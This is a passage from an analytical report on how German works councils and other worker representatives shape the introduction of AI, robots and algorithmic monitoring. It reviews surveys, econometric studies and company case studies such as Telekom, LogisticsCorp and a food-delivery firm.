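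The veto may go unused because managers know the rules and no longer propose systems that break them, in which case it works well as a deterrent. Or the works council may approve nearly everything management wants. To find out which is true, one would have to compare the first version of a system profile with the final one, or with the same vendor's product at a firm without such rules.

The study relies on company documents and interviews with works council members, who have reason to think well of their own agreements. It includes no measurements of stress, customer service or staff turnover before and after the manifesto. A year after the signing, both sides were still learning how to apply it. Telekom's rules therefore pass the configuration test, but there is no evidence either way on outcomes.

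The procedure also does not guarantee that the negotiators know what the affected employees know. The group works council negotiates centrally, while nearly a thousand works council members work at the local level. Haipeter and colleagues warn that it may be difficult to explain the central compromises to these local members and win their support. If a call-centre agent knows that a routing program keeps sending her the wrong customers, that information would have to pass through several layers of representatives before anyone could add it to a system profile.

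### Siemens, IBM and the Norwegian comparison

All German works councils have the same basic rights, so differences between companies show how much other factors matter. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares works council initiatives on AI tools in three German information and communications technology companies and investigates the conditions for worker influence. Haipeter and colleagues more briefly compare Telekom with Siemens and IBM Germany.

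IBM reached a company agreement on AI in 2020, two years before Telekom's manifesto. It grew out of an earlier framework agreement on IT systems that ruled out monitoring performance and behaviour. In a series of workshops, works council members, representatives of severely disabled employees, personnel staff and IBM's IT specialists learned how AI works and collected topics for an agreement. The talks focused on keeping decisions with people, giving them ways to intervene, and preventing discrimination. IBM sorts its AI applications by risk, as Telekom does, but it has not fully settled which systems count as intelligent.

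At Siemens, the works council had no general agreement on AI by 2023. It had obtained guidelines on data protection and storage, and "AI cards" that describe what each application does and how it might affect jobs and working conditions. These can reduce uncertainty among staff. But the works council still acted only after a system had been introduced, when most decisions about its purpose and design had already been made. Siemens then mainly used AI assistants such as chatbots, which may have made an agreement seem less urgent.

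Telekom's advantage therefore can't come from the law alone. Its works council also has a highly unionised workforce behind it, a long tradition of cooperation with management and enough people to run a specialist committee. IBM and Telekom both had earlier IT agreements that they could extend to AI. A works council with none of this would have to draft an agreement from scratch, perhaps with only one member who understands software.

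Research on smaller firms suggests that this problem is common. Several studies that Haipeter and colleagues review found that most works councils react to digital projects after the fact, often because they lack time, staff and technical knowledge. IG Metall, the metalworkers' union, tried to help through its "Arbeit 2020" project, in which consultants and union officials ran up to ten workshops at each participating workplace. Nearly 100 companies took part, and about 20 reached an agreement, mostly on the works council's right to participate in later projects. A cheaper form of help is Gemeinsame Arbeitsstelle RUB/IGM's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, an annotated model works agreement on AI, which is also meant for firms where management and the works council have usually fought.

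A comparison with Norway raises the question of whether workers need a veto. *Negotiating limits on algorithmic management in digitalised services* (Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady, 2023) examines call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. Both companies used software to monitor employees remotely and manage their work. Worker representatives at both used their institutions to protect employees' privacy and their discretion over how to do the job. They relied on different sources of power, including co-determination rights, the enforcement of data protection law, and established cooperation between management and labour.

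This suggests that strong unions can protect privacy without a German-style veto, at least where data protection law also supports them. The veto may still be needed in Germany, where many workplaces have weak unions. The study also covered only two companies, both with worker representation, so it can't show how much worse things would have been if nobody had negotiated.

### IG Metall lets its own staff experiment first

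Telekom and its works council agreed on general rules and now apply them to each new system. IG Metall, a union with about two million members, took a different approach with its own workforce. It employs 2,500 people, so it faces the same questions as any other employer of that size.

According to Neue Narrative's *Wie die IG Metall KI-Nutzung eingeführt hat, ohne die Belegschaft zu verunsichern*, the union's staff first tried out AI together in a protected setting. Their experience became the basis for binding agreements, which are supposed to encourage more use of AI in general but rule it out in some cases.

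There is a good case for this order. The Norwegian metalworkers of the early 1970s worked out what they wanted from computers only by investigating the systems in their own factories. People who have never used a chatbot may likewise worry about the wrong things or miss the real problems, and rules written too early could ban something useful.

An experiment can become permanent before anyone has agreed to it, because the works council will find it much harder to refuse a tool once a department has reorganised its work around it. German managers and works councils already fight about the length of pilot projects, along with external experts, performance monitoring and the handling of data. Staff at IG Metall could expect rules to come later, and they work for an organisation that exists to defend employees. Workers at an ordinary company would need firmer guarantees, such as an end date for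 the pilot and a promise not to use its data to assess anyone.

### How typical Telekom is

The best figures on works councils and AI come from *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026), a survey by the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin. Researchers interviewed managers at 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025. They also interviewed works council members at 224 of these companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025.

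Every company in the survey had a works council and at least 50 employees, and the researchers deliberately chose industries where AI is likely to be useful. In 2025, 62% of the companies used at least one AI application in regular operations. Bitkom's *KI und Mitbestimmung* (2026), a guide from the digital industry's association, puts the share among German companies at only 36%. The survey therefore covers relatively advanced firms with worker representation, which are not typical of German workplaces. Only 7% of establishments have a works council, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Arbeitgeber*, a news agency report from September 2026. These establishments tend to be large, so works councils still represent about a third of private-sector employees, down from half in 1996.

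Even in this favourable sample, only 53% of works councils took part in introducing new technology in 2025, 44% in monitoring its use and 35% in planning it. The law entitles all of them to information and consultation while the employer is still planning. Some may have received this legal minimum and not considered it real involvement, but many employers probably inform them too late or not at all. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack want stronger rights at the planning stage, because firms make the key design decisions then.

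The researchers describe two worlds of co-determination, one where management regularly involves the works council and one where the council has to fight for rights it already has. Both exist in every industry they studied, though the cooperative kind is somewhat more common in larger firms. The split persisted from 2024 to 2025, with no significant change in how often works councils took part.

However, written agreements have become much more common. The number of companies with a specific AI agreement rose from 4 to 31, though that is still only about 13% of the works councils interviewed. The sample differed between the two years, which could have distorted the comparison, but the number also rose among the 160 companies that took part in both, from 2 to 12. An agreement doesn't necessarily contain much, and the survey didn't cover whether these agreements restricted any system.

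Works councils have also become better informed. In 2025, 37% of those at companies using AI had received enough information from management to understand the technology, up from 25% the year before. The share with sufficient training opportunities rose from 42% to 57%. Yet only 17% had used the 2021 right to a paid expert, almost the same as in 2024, and they rated their access to outside advice as worse than before. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack suspect that works councils now need specialised advice that is hard to find. Disputes about what counts as AI may also play a part, since this right applies only to AI. In 2025, 28% of works council members reported such disputes with management.

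The survey also found that companies that involved their works councils tended to involve employees directly as well, and that employees at these companies were more accepting of AI. This is only a correlation, and as with the OECD's findings on consultation, good relations between staff and management could explain both the involvement and the acceptance. The type of company may also explain some of the difference, since acceptance was higher in information technology and finance and among highly educated workforces. The researchers asked managers and works council members, not employees themselves, how much employees accepted AI, and a works council member who helped to introduce a system may be inclined to think that colleagues like it.

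Even if involvement increases acceptance, it could do so without making the systems better. For instance, the survey offers little evidence that works councils get companies to withdraw bad systems. Some companies abandoned AI after a pilot project, including 40 that gave up an application in IT and 21 in human resources. But Krzywdzinski and Wotschack attribute this to excessive expectations, as the tools often failed to deliver the value companies had hoped for.

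### Employers and unions disagree about reform

German employers mainly complain that co-determination is slow. The BDA, the confederation of employers' associations, told parliament that it was unacceptable for a mere software update to require months of talks, possibly followed by conciliation. This could be a serious problem with AI, since vendors update their models frequently. An update might add a function for analysing staff to a system that the works council approved a few months earlier, but the council might also hold up an update that only fixes errors.

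Delay is expensive for employers, who also pay for experts, training and conciliation. They often can't be sure which rights apply. Covington's overview lists fourteen entries, from simple information to full co-determination, and advises employers to examine each system separately. Whether a chatbot needs an agreement may depend on which accounts employees use.

Good evidence on the size of the delay is harder to find. According to figures cited in BDA's *KI am Arbeitsplatz* (2026), 85% of German companies regard data protection as the biggest obstacle to using AI, 81% fear more legal restrictions, and 76% feel unsure because the legal framework is unclear. These figures concern legal rules in general and don't measure delays caused by works councils. The paper argues against new EU legislation and recommends collective agreements as a more flexible alternative.

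In September 2026 the BDA proposed deadlines for negotiations and a right for employers to make provisional decisions alone in particularly urgent cases. Its president, Rainer Dulger, argued that jobs are at risk when companies lose orders and digitalisation takes too long. Under the proposal, if a deadline passed without agreement on a major change such as a plant closure or redundancies, the employer could decide alone and the works council could only review the decision later. In urgent cases, employers could install a system first and negotiate afterwards, when staff already depend on it. Co-determination over such systems would become close to consultation unless the law defined "urgent" very narrowly.

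IG Metall rejected the proposals the next day. In the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *IG Metall*, its board member André Arenz replied that works councils protect employees' health and prevent management from making decisions alone at their expense. He also said that companies with co-determination do better work and are demonstrably better prepared for the future. Surveys of acceptance can't settle this claim about productivity.

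The unions want to extend co-determination. The Deutscher Juristentag (2026), an association of lawyers that debates legal reform, notes that they demand more rights over data protection, the issue on which the works council in Hesse lost its case. They also complain that works councils have little or no say when a company makes its decisions abroad. A German subsidiary may have to use whatever AI system its American parent has bought, and local managers can sympathise with the works council but have no power to change the system.

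The two sides have some common ground. The DGB has proposed a traffic-light system that would regulate each AI application according to its risk, much as Telekom's five levels do. Employers could then introduce harmless tools quickly, and works councils could spend their limited time on the dangerous ones. The two sides would still have to agree on who rates each system.

The German government announced in July 2026 that it wanted to make it easier and faster to introduce software and AI. According to Orrick's *German Government Reform Package* (2026), it does not intend to fundamentally challenge co-determination, and employers and unions are supposed to develop concrete proposals first. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung* (2026) reports that the DGB and BDA agreed in December on a joint position on the opportunities of AI for the economy, but could not agree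 on the role of co-determination.

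## Works councils and industrial robots in German factories

IG Metall says that companies with co-determination do better work, while employers complain that it slows them down. The spread of industrial robots gave economists a chance to test these claims by comparing how workers and output fare with and without a works council. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, followed 17,721 production workers in 718 German plants, some of which installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. Robots made workers more likely to keep their jobs at the plant, but only if the plant had a works council.

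### Finding a partner for each worker

The Institute for Employment Research (IAB) surveys around 15,000 German workplaces every year in its Establishment Panel. In 2019 it asked them about their use of robots from 2014 to 2018. The researchers linked the answers to social security records, which contain the dates, occupation and daily wage of each job. This let them follow workers who left for another employer or became unemployed.

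The researchers matched each worker at a plant that was about to get robots with a similar worker at a plant that never had any. They did this because plants that buy robots tend to be larger and more productive than those that don't, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The matched workers had the same sex, type of contract, broad occupation and industry, and were either both German or both foreign. They were also close in wage, work experience, plant size and their plant's general level of pay. Either both plants had a works council or neither did.

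Everyone in the sample was between 25 and 60 and had worked at the plant for at least two years before the robots came, which excludes specialists hired to run them. Some differences remained after matching. Workers in the robot plants had larger workplaces on average (452 people, against 361 for the workers they were matched with) and had been there for less time (13.4 years against 15.1).

The researchers then used an event study, which tracked the pairs from four years before the robots arrived at each plant to three years after. The partners' careers had developed similarly before the robots came, which makes it more plausible that they would have continued to do so without the robots.

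### Four more workers in every hundred

Three years after the robots arrived, 12% of production workers on average had left their original plant. In plants with a works council, workers who got robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to still be at their original plant than matched workers who didn't. In plants without a works council, robots had no such effect. The double difference is therefore 4 − 0 = 4 points, which is the study's estimate of how much a works council changes the effect of robots on job security.

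The subtraction is necessary because workers may stay longer in plants with works councils even without robots. If the researchers had compared only robot plants, they would have counted that stability as protection against robots. The subtraction removes this effect because each worker's partner benefits from it too.

The other main results work the same way. The −1 for older workers follows from the other two figures in its row.

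| Outcome | Effect of robots without a works council | Effect of robots with a works council | Double difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still at the same plant | About 0 | +4 points | +4 points |
| In any job | −1 point | 0 | +1 point |
| In any job, aged 55 and over | −3 points | −1 point | +2 points |
| Daily wage of routine manual workers who stayed | −3.5% | About 0 | +3.5% |

In the first row, the 12% is an average across plants, and the 4 points are a gap between two comparisons. Those who left also include people who quit for a better job. The row therefore does not support the claim in Böckler Impuls' *Mitbestimmter Fortschritt nützt allen* (2025), a summary from a union-linked foundation, that works councils reduce the risk of losing one's job from 12% to 8%.

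The first two rows show that having a works council raised the chance of staying by 4 percentage points but the chance of having any job by only 1, which suggests that most workers who stayed because of the works council would otherwise have found another job. Workers aged 55 and over were about as likely as younger ones to stay because of the works council, but their overall employment rose by 2 percentage points. That is a large effect, since on average only about 2.5% of older workers had no job three years after the robots came. The study counts anyone who worked at least one day in a year as employed, but older workers also benefited more than younger ones when employment was measured in days.

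The estimates are less certain than a sample of nearly 18,000 workers suggests. The paper's graphs show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%. The researchers also calculated these intervals as if each matched pair were independent. But workers in the same plant are affected together when it buys robots, loses an order or gets a new manager, so the number of plants matters more than the number of workers. Only 215 plants in the survey had newly adopted robots, and 43% of them had a works council.

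### Where replacing people is easy

The protection depended on the local labour market. The researchers ranked plants by vacancies per job seeker in the occupations and area that each plant hired from. Works councils increased retention during automation in the quarter of plants with the fewest vacancies per job seeker, where staff were easiest to replace. In the other plants, robots had similar effects on retention with and without a works council. When the researchers split the plants into halves instead, the pattern was the same but weaker.

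The effect appeared where employers had most to gain from replacing people, which suggests that works councils protected jobs mainly through bargaining power. If they had done so by telling managers something useful about the workforce, they should have helped at least as much where replacements were scarce. In the care home, a works council would do little for nurses' job security if management could not find other nurses, but it could do a lot for kitchen staff whom management could replace within a week.

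### Wages, and the people who were not hired

Robots and works councils together had no measurable effect on the average production worker's wage. But robots reduced the pay of workers in simple, repetitive manual jobs in plants without a works council, while these workers' pay stayed roughly the same in plants with one. Co-author Oliver Schlenker puts the loss without a works council at about 3.5% in *Technologisation*, a press release from his research institute, ZEW. According to the release, wages can fall when automation pushes people into less skilled jobs. Works councils do not negotiate wages directly, but they can influence a worker's pay grade. Older workers' wages show a similar pattern, although the estimate is imprecise. The wage figures cover only people who stayed at the plant, so they could partly reflect who left.

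Some of this protection may have disadvantaged other people. Plants with works councils hired significantly fewer new workers around the time they adopted robots, although their total employment changed much as it did in other plants that adopted them. In a later EconPol Forum article, Findeisen and colleagues add that works councils limited the earnings gains of employees outside production. This kept automation from increasing inequality within the workforce, but an engineer at such a plant might have earned more without the works council.

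*Unions and Automation Risk*, which used data on individual workplaces, similarly found that automation can increase the hiring of junior and unskilled production workers, but that unions cancel out this increase. Young people might otherwise have benefited from robots. Müller and Plümpe (2025), in *Wie Roboter die betriebliche Beschäftigungsstruktur verändern*, found that German plants with robots employed more young people, technicians, engineers and managers, while the number of older workers and of low-skilled workers in routine jobs stagnated. Job applicants can't vote for the works council, so its members have little reason to weigh an unfilled vacancy against a colleague's job.

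### Better machines and more training

The researchers explain the results partly through "so-so" automation, which replaces workers but makes production only slightly cheaper. Suppose a robot saves a plant €100,000 a year in wages and costs €95,000 a year to run. It is worth buying if the plant can dismiss the workers it replaces. If the works council makes the plant retrain and keep them at a cost of €20,000 a year, the robot loses money, and management has to look for one that also increases output or quality. The works council would then improve the choice of machine even if its members knew nothing about robots.

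The plant data partly fit this story. Plants with and without works councils had about the same number of robots per worker. But in plants with a works council, the share of robots that were "cage robots", large and versatile machines that have to operate behind a fence, was 17 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from just above zero to 33 points. These plants also seemed to have fewer robots costing less than €50,000, but that difference was not statistically significant.

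Whether a robot is fenced off is a crude indicator of quality, since a plant might prefer caged robots because of what it makes or how much space it has. The theory also implies that works councils should prevent some robot purchases, but the researchers found no systematic difference in how often plants with and without works councils adopted robots. Managers may have replaced poor projects with better ones, but the study does not record what any works council asked for.

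Training and productivity are easier to compare over time. The table covers plants that adopted robots and shows how much higher both measures were in plants with a works council than in similar plants without one. The 95% intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Gap in favour of plants with a works council | Before the robots | Around their arrival | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
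| Share of workers in training | 5 points (−7 to 16) | 15 points (4 to 25) | 7 points (−4 to 18) |
| Value added per worker | 12% (−17% to 52%) | 16% (−5% to 42%) | 30% (9% to 55%) |

The training result is the more convincing of the two because the gap widened when the robots arrived and then narrowed again, as we would expect if plants were preparing people for new machines. Low-skilled workers shared about equally in the increase, although only 18% of them received any training in a typical year before the robots arrived. Workers may also have been more willing to learn skills specific to their plant once they expected to stay there.

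The evidence that productivity grew more in plants with works councils is weaker than it looks. Findeisen and colleagues base this conclusion on the productivity gap between plants with and without councils, which rose from 12% to 30% after the plants adopted robots. But the 12% estimate is so imprecise that the gap could easily have been 30% all along. The gap is statistically significant only after robot adoption, which does not show that the increase itself is significant.

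Schlenker says in the press release that works councils make sure that suitable robots are installed and workers are properly trained. The paper is more cautious and calls this part of the analysis descriptive.

### Why some plants have works councils

Plants with works councils differ systematically from plants without them. Employees have to take the initiative to elect a council, and in 2015 only 9% of workers in plants with 5 to 50 employees had one, compared with 89% in plants with more than 500. Plants with councils are also more productive on average and pay better. If they also have better managers, those managers, rather than the councils, might be the reason workers are kept on and trained.

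Findeisen and colleagues can rule out the simplest versions of this objection. The double difference cancels out any permanent advantage that makes workers in works council plants stay longer, as well as any effect that robots have everywhere. The results held when they allowed workers in large plants to follow a different trend. When they controlled for investment in information technology or buildings (a sign of expansion) made at the same time as the robots, the estimates for the later years were larger but less precise.

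The study cannot rule out that something else about these plants changes how they use robots. For example, a family firm that plans decades ahead may accept a works council and also retrain its workers, but it would have retrained them without the council. Union strength could also play a part, because the researchers did not match workers on whether a collective agreement covered their plant. IZA World of Labor's *Do works councils raise or lower firm productivity?* reviews earlier research and reports that works councils are more likely to raise productivity where there is collective bargaining. It also finds that the average productivity effect has shrunk over the last 20 years, which is another reason to be cautious about the 30%.

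Ideally, researchers would study a reform that required works councils in some plants and not others. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, explain that such reforms are rare, but they found one for company boards. A 1994 German law abolished the rule that gave workers a third of supervisory board seats, but only for stock corporations founded after 10 August of that year. Companies founded just before and just after that date should otherwise be similar. The board seats had no detectable effect on wages, and the researchers could rule out an increase of more than about 4%. Companies with worker representatives invested, if anything, slightly more. In Finland, where a 1991 reform introduced board representation, they found small wage gains and somewhat larger productivity gains.

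A worker on a supervisory board has different powers from a works council, so these results do not contradict the robot study. But they make very large effects less plausible, and they make it doubtful that giving workers a say does serious damage.

Another approach is to compare plants that all have a works council but differ in who sits on it. The University of Bonn (2025) describes a study of German companies where the share of blue-collar representatives rose after an election or a member's retirement. Job security improved and wages remained stable. Retirements are useful for this comparison because representatives who leave at 65 are not leaving in response to planned layoffs. The study did not look at robots, but it supports the view that works councils themselves protect jobs, because the comparison does not depend on why a plant has one.

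### Employee representation in the rest of Europe

There is also little sign outside Germany that worker representation keeps new technology out. *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023) uses a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces. Those with a works council, union or similar body were more likely to use robots and advanced digital tools such as big data analytics.

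Economists have often predicted that worker representation discourages automation. An employer may hesitate to buy an expensive machine if workers can later demand a large share of the profits, and consultation may take so long that the opportunity passes. But representation could also increase automation for reasons workers would dislike. If representatives push up wages or make dismissals difficult, machines become cheaper by comparison. An employer might also automate to weaken a union that goes on strike.

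The survey offers little support for these less friendly explanations. The link between representation and technology did not depend on whether representatives influenced dismissals, it was stronger in countries with weaker employment protection, and past strikes did not explain it. The link largely disappeared once Belloc and colleagues accounted for representatives' influence on training, working time and the organisation of work, and for how the workplace shared information. For robots, the link came mainly from industries with much unpleasant and physically demanding work, where employees might well ask for a machine to lift heavy parts.

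To get closer to cause and effect, the researchers used a method called regression discontinuity on firms in Italy, where workers can establish a representative body only in firms with more than 15 employees. A firm with 16 employees should be much like one with 15, apart from this right, so if investment jumps at the threshold, representation is a plausible reason.

In the researchers' preferred analysis, representation raised the share of firms acquiring advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points and had no significant effect on robots. It also led to more training and more changes to production processes, but did not alter the make-up of the workforce. The results depended on the type of technology and on statistical choices, and they apply only to firms near the threshold, which are much smaller than the typical German plant that uses robots. Belloc and colleagues also cite earlier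 German research that found works councils reduced the use of digital technology, except in plants with many physically demanding jobs.

### More monitoring where employees have representatives

The spread of technology is harder to welcome when it is used to monitor workers. *Contested Transparency* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2023) used the same European survey to study workplaces that use "data analytics to monitor employee performance", which about 27% did. After allowing for size, industry, country and other characteristics, workplaces with employee representation were 3.6 percentage points more likely to monitor people in this way, and more likely to have expanded such monitoring in the previous three years.

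The researchers then applied the regression discontinuity method to many countries at once. Because each country has its own legal threshold for representation, they calculated how many employees each workplace was above or below its country's threshold and compared workplaces within four employees of it. The share of workplaces with representation and the share using digital monitoring were each 4.6 percentage points higher just above the threshold than just below it.

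If the threshold affects monitoring only through representation, these two numbers imply that practically every workplace that gained representatives because of it also started monitoring its employees. That effect is too large to be credible. Chance may have inflated the estimate, or the threshold may also change something else that affects monitoring. The increase in monitoring was no longer significant in narrower comparisons or among firms with a single site. Some countries also apply the threshold to the whole firm, while the survey recorded only the size of the workplace. The direction of the result may still be right, especially since it matches the simple correlation.

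The researchers explain the finding with a labour-discipline model. An employer can't fully observe how hard people work, so it pays them more than they could get elsewhere and dismisses those it catches underperforming. In the model, a worker's best choice of effort is

effort = a × m × (w − w₀) / d

Here a is how much effort raises the chance of good results, m is the chance that the employer notices poor work, w is the wage, w₀ is what the worker would get after being dismissed, and d is how burdensome effort feels. Digital monitoring increases m, and it increases a because managers can see where work gets stuck. But it also increases d, because people who feel watched lose some of their commitment.

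For example, suppose monitoring doubles both m and d and changes nothing else. Effort stays the same, and the employer has wasted its money on the software. Now suppose employee representatives negotiate limits on how managers may use the data, and as a result m rises by only half and d does not rise. Effort then rises by half, and the software may be worth buying even after the cost of the negotiations.

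With other numbers, representation would discourage monitoring, so the model can't predict which effect is larger. In another version of the paper, Burdin, Dughera and colleagues call the finding unexpected. They therefore used the model to explain a result they already had, which supports the model less than a successful prediction would.

On this reading, more monitoring is a sign of trust, and employees accept it because someone they elected has made sure that managers can't use it against them. Worker representatives in German and Norwegian call centres have negotiated such limits. The researchers found similar results in countries where the law gives representatives special rights over monitoring technology, and the link remained after they allowed for strikes and a bad atmosphere at work.

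But the survey recorded only whether a workplace used monitoring, not what data it collected or whether anyone lost pay or a job because of it. Representatives may have objected and lost, or accepted monitoring in return for something else. A workplace where the works council had banned individual rankings would look the same in the data as one where the council had been ignored. Researchers would have to read the agreements and ask employees to distinguish trust from weak protection.

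In the paper's analysis of innovation, digital monitoring was associated with more small improvements in production where a workplace had both employee representation and many jobs that involve solving unfamiliar problems. This fits the idea that people share suggestions more freely when they feel protected. But the results are of limited help here because the researchers present the analysis as exploratory, and the pattern did not appear for new products or more radical changes in production.

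### From robots to AI

The German robot study measured jobs, pay, training and output, which also matter when a company introduces AI. It provides little evidence about the quality of the work itself. For example, a rostering program could ruin the sleep of nurses in the care home even if they all kept their jobs and wages.

AI may also threaten different people than robots did. Robots mainly took over routine manual tasks, and older production workers gained most from having a works council. *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), published by Germany's ifo Institute, finds that employment is falling among young people starting their careers in occupations where AI can do much of the work, while overall employment remains stable. If companies respond to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners, a works council that protects existing staff may have little to object to. It could also make matters worse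 for applicants, as works councils may have done in plants that used robots.

AI also has a wider range of uses than robots. Agnolin and Gonzalez Rostani, who study the effects of technology on unions, distinguish between technologies that displace workers, augment their abilities or monitor them. The German evidence is most relevant to AI that displaces workers. Works councils have stronger legal rights over AI that monitors workers than they had over robots, which could give them more influence. But they can use these rights only if they know what the software does, and the Weizenbaum survey found that many works councils join AI projects late or not at all. AI systems can also gain new functions with every update, while robots change little after delivery.

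The Oxford Internet Institute's project *Worker Voice and AI Adoption* is now studying AI directly. It runs from November 2025 to September 2028 and combines administrative records of German firms with new surveys of employers to find out how works councils affect whether firms adopt AI, which kind they choose and how they use it. This would fill the largest gap in the robot study, in which the effects of works councils could only be inferred from fences and prices. The researchers will still have to separate the effect of having a works council from the effect of being the kind of firm that has one.

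## A factory experiment on redesigning algorithmic management

The German robot study found that works councils protected jobs, but the researchers never observed a council negotiating over a machine. Anna Milanez of the OECD studied this kind of negotiation directly in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (2025). She ran a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated algorithmic management system. Changes to the simulation affected both the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs.

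Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed how the system should work. Milanez concludes that such consultations can lead to an agreed design that, in the participants' judgment, preserves the firm's productivity gains and improves the workers' jobs.

### What the participants' judgement is worth

*Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) cites the experiment in support of the Quality Jobs Act, a planned EU law with a chapter on algorithmic management. The summary above the article presents the experiment as a finding that consultation preserved productivity gains and improved job quality. Milanez's conclusion is about how the participants judged their design, not about actual output or working conditions.

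People who have just negotiated a compromise have some reason to think well of it, and research on procedural justice suggests they might do so even if it achieved little. The finding is therefore better evidence that people accepted the compromise than that it improved outcomes. Managers shared the judgement, which strengthens the finding somewhat, since they have no obvious reason to praise a design that would reduce output.

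Milanez's summary of the experiment omits the number of participants, the settings they changed, and how she measured productivity and job quality. *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* calls for further research with more participants, sectors and countries to substantiate the findings, so the sample was probably small.

The summary also mentions no comparison group in which managers redesigned the system without consulting anyone. Suppose a team assembles 100 units an hour under the supplier's default settings, and the workers rate the job at 4 out of 10. After consultation, the team assembles 99 units and the rating rises to 7. If the production manager could have reached 99 units and a rating of 6 by changing the settings without consulting the workers, consultation contributed only one of the three points, and the other two came from the new settings.

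People also agree more easily about a simulation than about their own upcoming work, because nobody loses pay if the design turns out badly and nobody has to persuade a supplier to build it, as the Nordic graphic workers had to.

Simulation has the advantage that people can try out a system before anyone depends on it, as with the graphic workers' mock-ups. It also raises the trade-off between output and job quality, which union contracts and works agreements rarely cover.

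The closest evidence that measures outcomes against a comparison group is more general. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2025), in *Voice at Work*, examined Finland's 1991 board reform, whose main purpose was to improve communication between staff and management. The reform modestly raised productivity and made firms slightly more likely to survive. It had no effect on how often workers quit, and at most small positive effects on other measures of job quality. Shop-floor representation, which Finland introduced in 2008, had similarly limited effects.

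The Finnish firms gained a little, as the knowledge claim predicts, and their workers hardly noticed a difference. These results make it less likely that consultation alone will produce large gains for both, although they don't concern algorithms and the workers had a voice but no veto.

### Motion sensors at a logistics company

Studying a real system shows more about what each side knows and when that knowledge matters. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling (2024) followed the introduction of motion-tracking software at a logistics company they call "LogisticsCorp", which had more than 10,000 employees. The supplier, "AnalyticsTech", had about 50 employees.

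LogisticsCorp's central production managers knew how many deliveries each site handled and how long these took in total, but they couldn't explain why a particular process was slow. Their head said a lot had come from "gut feeling". AnalyticsTech offered to measure the work. For two weeks, workers wear sensors and other sensors record from fixed points in the building, each producing 3,000 to 4,000 data points a second. An AI program classifies the movements, for example as walking, bending or lifting. The software then calculates walking distances, waiting times and the share of movements that strain the body.

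The software could also monitor individual workers in real time, so German law required the works council's agreement. The central works council's IT committee checked the plans against data protection law, and the company and the works council agreed on a trial at four sites, each with the consent of its local works council. Afterwards they signed an agreement. Under it, workers may refuse to take part, and the company may use the data only anonymously and only to improve processes. It may not record anyone during breaks.

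This passes the configuration test because the agreement forbids a function the software has. Krzywdzinski and colleagues also credit talks with the works council and local managers for persuading headquarters to look for faults in the process rather than in individual performance. That is plausible but hard to prove, since headquarters started without specific cost-cutting targets and may never have wanted to monitor individuals.

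The agreement did less to address the system's objective. Management expected to use the figures from the best sites to set targets for the others, so even anonymous data can lead to more pressure on a slow site. Aloisi and De Stefano warn more generally that a system can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets.

### How workers lost their influence

Several groups had knowledge that the project needed, but at different times.

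| Group | What it knew | When this gave it influence |
|---|---|---|
| Central production managers | Company standards and totals for each site | Throughout, as they started the project and set its goals |
| AnalyticsTech | How to collect and process movement data | Until LogisticsCorp had trained its own engineers, which took several years |
| Works council | The rules on monitoring and, after the trial, how the software functions | Before the rollout, when management needed its agreement |
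| Local managers | How their site works and whether a result is plausible | From the first talks to the final suggestions |
| Workers | Where the work goes wrong, such as awkward postures, faulty machines and waiting | While the engineers prepared and carried out the measurement |
| Process engineers | How to connect a chart with what happens on the floor | Mainly during the analysis, which they led |

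Before measuring anything, the engineers surveyed the workers about problems and visited the site to learn how each task was done. One engineer explained that they always look at the process, talk to people and form initial assumptions before collecting data to check those assumptions. This supports the knowledge claim, since the engineers did not learn where to look from the data, even at 4,000 data points a second.

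Workers could also spoil the data. Engineers reported that people who distrusted the measurement left their sensors off, removed them from the measuring points or deliberately worked more slowly. Management therefore worked hard to assure workers that it would not monitor individuals or cut jobs. The explanations remained technical and hard to understand, and workers repeatedly called themselves "lab rats". Most eventually accepted the measurement because they trusted the works council and their shift leaders, though they didn't really understand what it was for.

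Once LogisticsCorp had the data, it stopped involving the workers. An engineer might go through 500 charts in one project and work out suggestions with local managers, such as a new layout to reduce walking, a packaging machine where people had to wait, or different shelving where they had to bend too much. Some of these changes would clearly benefit workers, but the workers had no part in choosing them, and the company held no workshops where they could discuss improvements with management.

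Krzywdzinski and colleagues conclude that such software can concentrate knowledge among experts and make workers' ideas seem unnecessary. In their interviews with AnalyticsTech's managers, they could not identify any customer that used the technology to give workers more power.

The study does not establish that the software caused the exclusion, because it describes no earlier period when LogisticsCorp did hold improvement workshops. Its 16 formal interviews were with managers, engineers and data scientists. The researchers spoke to workers only informally, during two days at one site. They also did not measure whether the changes raised output or reduced strain, so it is unclear whether the company lost anything by leaving workers out of the analysis. A packer might, for example, have pointed out a problem the engineers had missed, such as new shelving that would block the route to the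 loading bay.

Workers had the most bargaining power before and during the measurement, and they used it to get assurances about monitoring and jobs. They could have asked for a part in the analysis at the same time, as Krzywdzinski and colleagues advise employee representatives to do. If the care home wanted to track how nurses move around a ward, the works council would do well to settle who will interpret the results before anyone puts on a sensor.

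### A food-delivery app that the works council could not understand

Even an active works council can fail to influence software if it can't find out how the software works. *Algorithmic Management in the Food Delivery Sector* is a case study of a large German delivery company, with 14 interviews from 2022 and 2023. The company employs its couriers, some permanently, which is unusual in the industry. Its app assigns orders, plans routes and continually records each courier's location and speed.

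The works council had the same legal rights as the one at LogisticsCorp and used them vigorously. It went to the labour court and the conciliation board, and it called in an outside IT expert, which few German works councils do. Management still gave it little insight into the app. Works council members and individual couriers tried to figure out the algorithm themselves, partly by writing Python programs.

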